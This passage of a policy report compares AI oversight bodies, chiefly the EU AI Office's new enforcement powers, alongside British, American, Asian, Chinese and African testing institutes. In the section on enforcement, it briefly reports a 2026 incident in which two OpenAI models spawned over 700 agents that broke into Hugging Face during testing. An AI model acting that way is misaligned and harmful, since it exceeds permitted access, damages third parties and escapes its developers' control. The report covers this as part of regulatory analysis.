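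The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove it another way, so Meta gains much less by refusing the code than it would have by refusing the Seoul commitments.

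For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies informally. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but did not delay the enforcement powers.

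The EU AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. As a last resort it can have a model withdrawn from the market, a power British MPs want a UK regulator to have. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

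### The first four months of enforcement

The Office has deliberately been slow to use these powers. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice, and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU system therefore usually works much like AISI's, except that both sides know the Office can use its formal powers if dialogue fails.

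Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right for all of them, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked about:

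- protection against theft of the model, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access outside evaluators get
- what the company does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors a model after release.

The third question asks for exactly what is missing from the British and American record, an account of what companies do with the flaws that outsiders report. The Office can insist on an answer. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it ignores that too. But the public may never see the answers. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the rules had already forced companies to hand over information, and declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

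In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In early November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's hacking incidents, asking how many there had been, which models caused them and which took place in Europe. In one of the incidents, two OpenAI models had generated more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

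Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that she lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report information they don't have, even when the law requires reporting, and Neal Swaelens also made this point about the British proposal.

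It is also unclear how far the Act covers those incidents, because they happened during testing, before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. No court has settled this. If the lawmakers are right, the strongest AI law in force would not cover the kind of failure that most alarmed governments in 2026.

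Staffing also limits the Office. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The whole Office has about 125 people, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. Benifei and other critics think it needs far more people.

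The EU has the power to demand access to AI models, but this has not guaranteed it early access. After the US export controls in June, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, which AISI had examined before release. An EU official told AFP anonymously that such a delay could happen again.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Even an official with full access would see the results of those choices but could not compare them between companies, because no rule requires providers to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed the blunter remedy of putting EU safety teams inside the labs.

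### What companies altered because of the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the clearest example of a document that exists because of legislation. The company wrote it to meet the baseline requirements of the EU code and of California's law for frontier developers. It covers hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same four risks that the EU names alongside threats to fundamental rights. Its definition of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, comes from California's law.

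Harmful manipulation is the most telling of the four. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, then returned to the subject a year later in the document it wrote for regulators. But OpenAI describes its approach there as "exploratory", and thinks that monitoring a released model will often deal with manipulation better than testing the model before release. The law led OpenAI to address the topic in writing again, but does not seem to have produced a test yet.

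The framework also acknowledges NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and METR's early proposal for safety policies, so voluntary guidance had some influence too. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the legal minimum.

Training data gives a cleaner test of the law's effect, because hardly any leading developer wanted to disclose it and no safety body had asked. The EU's legal duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce it. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, which they scored on 242 measures of clarity, completeness and usability. In a later article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they reported that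 four of the five passed. Swiss AI, a public research project, had the best summary, for its Apertus model, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries by March. Providers have until August 2027 to write them for models that were already on the market when the duty began, so some of the missing summaries are not yet due. But the later deadline doesn't cover the open-weight GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began.

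When the legal duty carried no penalties, most summaries came from groups that already believed in openness. The more than 30 companies that received the August request on copyright had not published proper summaries either. If most of them publish one within a year of the request, which anyone could check online, enforcement will be the most likely reason, since nothing else about the duty has changed.

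It is harder to tell whether signing the code makes a difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of AI models for use in public administration, includes a score for how well providers document their models, based on 21 questions derived from the code and the Commission's documentation form. But comparing signatories with other companies on that score would be a weak test of the code, because 33 of the 39 models came out before the obligations began, and nearly all are open-weight models, whose makers tend to publish more anyway.

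### Legal force against voluntary access

| | EU AI Office | AISI | CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to compel | Yes, since August 2026 | None | None |
| Access to new models | Waited months for Mythos | Tested Mythos before release, but lost access to some models in September 2026 | Agreements with all five major US developers |
| Clearest change at a company | OpenAI's framework for regulators | Fixes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent |
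| What the public learns | That requests went out, but not the answers | Trends, incidents and some named results | No new test reports since summer 2026 |

On the evidence so far, the voluntary bodies have changed products more than the EU has, though the EU has brought about more change in documents. British and American testers found specific flaws, with recorded dates and fixes, whereas no one has yet identified a model that a company made safer because the EU's AI Office told it to.

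Some of that gap exists because AISI had been testing models for nearly three years when the EU's powers began, and a regulator rarely finishes a case in four months. Some of it comes from secrecy. The Office has no reason to announce that a company quietly fixed something during a compliance dialogue, while OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to publicise their cooperation with friendly testers.

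Bodies that rely on voluntary access and those with legal powers also ask for different things. A developer will often cooperate voluntarily on jailbreaks because it benefits from hearing about them, but it gains nothing by telling authors which books it trained on, so an institute without legal powers would not have got that information. Legal powers therefore matter most where a company's interests conflict with the public's. Incident reporting is one such case, and it is the only item on the British MPs' list that ministers have so far agreed to legislate on.

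### Asian bodies and business growth

Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India have few frontier AI companies. Their governments mainly want local firms to build and adopt AI, and they treat safety partly as a way to achieve this.

Singapore's approach is the closest to AISI's idea of testing, but it focuses on organisations that use AI. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the government's testing framework, ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot with the media and technology agency. It paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including hospitals and banks, with 16 specialist testing firms. The published lessons were that testers had to work out which failures mattered in each setting, existing test data was rarely good enough, and an AI model used to grade another needed careful human checks. The pilot gave testing firms customers, at least briefly, but nobody has measured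 whether the organisations kept buying tests afterwards.

Japan's economy ministry oversees the agency that hosts the country's AI safety institute. It also runs a much larger programme, GENIAC, which helps companies pay for the computing they need to train their own models. GENIAC supported 10 projects in its first round, 20 in its second and 24 in its third, and participants have released a series of models built for Japanese. The safety institute has a smaller role later in the process, providing guides to evaluating and attacking models that these companies can choose whether to use.

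In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete for state support in building a national foundation model, with a budget of around 530 billion won (roughly $380 million). In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated two of them, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used components from a Chinese model, and the ministry wanted the winner to be independent. The government could also eliminate a company over a safety test, so a contest like this gives it more influence over companies than the South Korean institute's consortium, which had 24 companies, universities and research bodies at its launch and which members can leave at any time.

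South Korea's approach is also no longer purely voluntary. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of very large models. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with 3% of turnover in the EU, so a large company could treat it as a small fee. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

India's safety institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years, much of it for subsidised computing. The mission has also funded safety research, with eight projects in a first round and five in a second. The second round drew more than 400 submissions, and the winners included tools for detecting deepfakes and a system for testing the security of language models. Most of the teams came from universities, and a few companies were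 partners.

These programmes have changed what local firms can afford, and they have probably increased the supply of AI more than they have improved its safety. None of the four provides good evidence about frontier developers. An American company faces little risk from a Japanese guide, although it may well read one before selling to a Japanese bank.

### The international network and its joint tests

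The testing bodies first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The group has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as the new names of the British and American bodies did, and describes the work members have done together.

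| Joint test | What members tested | What they learned about measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | One open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, made-up answers and several languages | Small differences in method changed the results |
| First half of 2025 | Two open-weight models' safeguards in ten languages, from English to Kiswahili and Telugu | Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and automated grading needed human checks |
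| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Testers need to read what an agent did at each step, because its final answer can hide a failure |

As intended, the network learned more about testing than about the models. The problem was that institutes can get very different scores for the same model. If two institutes each put 100 randomly chosen questions to a model whose true score is 60%, their results could differ by up to about 14 points by chance alone. When AISI spent an extra fortnight on the software that lets a model use tools, the model's score rose by nearly ten points. If only one of the two institutes did that work, their governments could publish figures more than 20 points apart for the same model, and a company would quote the one it preferred.

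On 12 February 2026, days before a global AI summit in India, the network published a statement, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, listed by the UK AI Security Institute. Agreement on how to run and report a test is useful because it lets one institute check another's work, but it doesn't settle how much danger is too much, which is the decision companies care about most. Thurnherr thinks that each country might rightly want to set such thresholds itself, but that countries should agree on the evidence about how likely a harm is.

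Developers would benefit once one country accepted another's test results. An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested something similar for models trained offshore. So far the network has compared testing methods on models that anyone can download, and its tests have not replaced any national test.

### What members share and hold back

At the San Francisco meeting, members promised to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to withhold. Thurnherr proposes that AISI and its US counterpart share information by default when doing so would do some good, the information contains no company secrets, and a leak could not help someone build more dangerous systems.

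That covers evaluation standards, software such as Inspect, lessons about running an institute, and definitions of an AI incident. The other extreme, in her view, is access to unreleased models, companies' proprietary information and detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers. These might still be shared with a single trusted ally, as in the joint testing agreement between AISI and the US institute.

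Rivalry between states is another reason for institutes to be cautious about sharing, besides the risk that companies will stop giving them information. A test result can point a competitor towards research it hadn't thought of, and a method for drawing out a dangerous ability can teach an attacker to draw it out too. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing might lead every institute to use the same methods, leaving none in a position to notice a shared mistake.

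Her proposal does not record what members do, and it dated quickly, as she expected. When she wrote it, the US and UK institutes both had privileged access to information and a motive to win the network's trust. By late 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its test results, and the White House had briefly withheld new American models from AISI. The exchange of information now depends at least as much on decisions in Washington as on any rule about sensitivity.

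Incident definitions are the most urgent of the items she would share freely. The EU already collects incident reports, Britain plans to, and California requires them. If each defines an incident differently, nobody will be able to combine the reports, and the whole world will lack the overall picture that Virkkunen complained was missing.

### China's counterparts

China has no single equivalent of AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents a network of universities and state-linked institutes, and separate bodies in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai do their own research. None of these bodies belongs to the international network.

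The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Zeng Yi of the institute led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax, the British Standards Institution and two people from SaferAI, which audited companies' safety frameworks.

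A survey of 24 countries used 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. Most had built institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation, accountability and verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The survey's writing group warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

The report's conclusions, which include testing for dangerous abilities before release against thresholds set in advance, could have come from a British select committee. This is some evidence that Chinese institutions and firms share concerns about these abilities, and Chinese bodies may find it easier to say so through an international report than at home. It is less clear that the firms will act on these concerns, because contributing to a report doesn't commit them to anything. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments but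 had never published the framework it promised. DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose models the US centre tested, did not contribute to the report. EU law may reach Chinese developers sooner than any dialogue between institutes, because the AI Office has already sent several of them binding requests.

### The case for an African institute

Kenya is the only African founding member of the network, and Africa has no institute on the scale of the European or Asian ones. People who want one argue that the risks differ there, because few developers test safeguards in African languages and elections with little local news coverage are more exposed to fake audio and video. They add that outsiders tend to test for the dangers their own governments fear. The network's multilingual exercise supports the point about languages, since safeguards held up less well outside English and the exercise covered only one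 African language, Kiswahili. A small team with native speakers could add to what AISI knows without access to secret information.

The doubts are about funding and bargaining power. An Africa-wide institute would need either steady contributions from many governments or a foreign donor, and a donor that was also an AI company would raise the same conflict of interest as the British Biosecurity Lab. Frontier developers earn little in most African markets, so they would have little commercial reason to delay a release for an African test. A joint institute could bargain better than 50 national ones, but it might get more done at first by publishing tests of open-weight models, which it could test without the developers' permission. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, already contributed to the Chinese-led report, so potential partners are not only in the West.

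### Britain and the G20

Britain will chair the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, and presents itself, with some justification, as an "honest broker" on AI. It convened the first AI safety summit, and its testing body, AISI, is the best funded. Britain also includes China in talks that the American government would rather avoid, as it did at Bletchley. AISI has published embarrassing findings about American models and about itself.

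A broker needs to be independent of the parties, though, and Britain falls well short of that. In September, a White House request was enough to interrupt AISI's access to new models, so Beijing could reasonably question Britain's neutrality. Britain also has commercial interests, including its stakes in AI startups and the £200 million of credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised its new lab.

The EU wants a similar role. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with the main developers on pacing AI development, and argues that the AI Act puts Europe in a position to shape global efforts. The EU has a working law and Britain has testers whom the companies trust, but neither can achieve much without the US, which opposes binding rules and has most of the leading developers. The G20 could realistically aim for something the US has less reason to refuse, such as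 a common definition of an AI incident.

### The limits of comparing a few countries

These comparisons can suggest explanations but can't test them properly. The bodies differ in legal power, budget, age, whether frontier developers have their headquarters nearby, and the size of the market they can block access to. Even if each of these five features had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and the report's opening table has only 11 bodies. The EU is also the only one with heavy penalties, so comparisons can't separate the effect of its law from the effects of the EU's other characteristics.

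A law in one country can also change how companies behave in another, which can distort comparisons between the two. OpenAI wrote one framework for the EU and California, and British customers can read it too. Comparing its conduct in Britain and the EU would show no difference even if EU law had caused the whole change, so the comparison would understate the law's effect. The GDPR studies had the opposite problem, because investment that moved from Europe to America made the law's effect look larger than it was.

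Comparing the same company's practices at different dates avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. Under the AI Act, providers that released a model just before 2 August 2025 got two extra years to write its training summary. Researchers could compare the documentation of models released a few weeks either side of that date, by the same developer where possible, to see what the duty added. They would need to check that companies hadn't rushed out models to beat the deadline, and there may be only a dozen suitable pairs.
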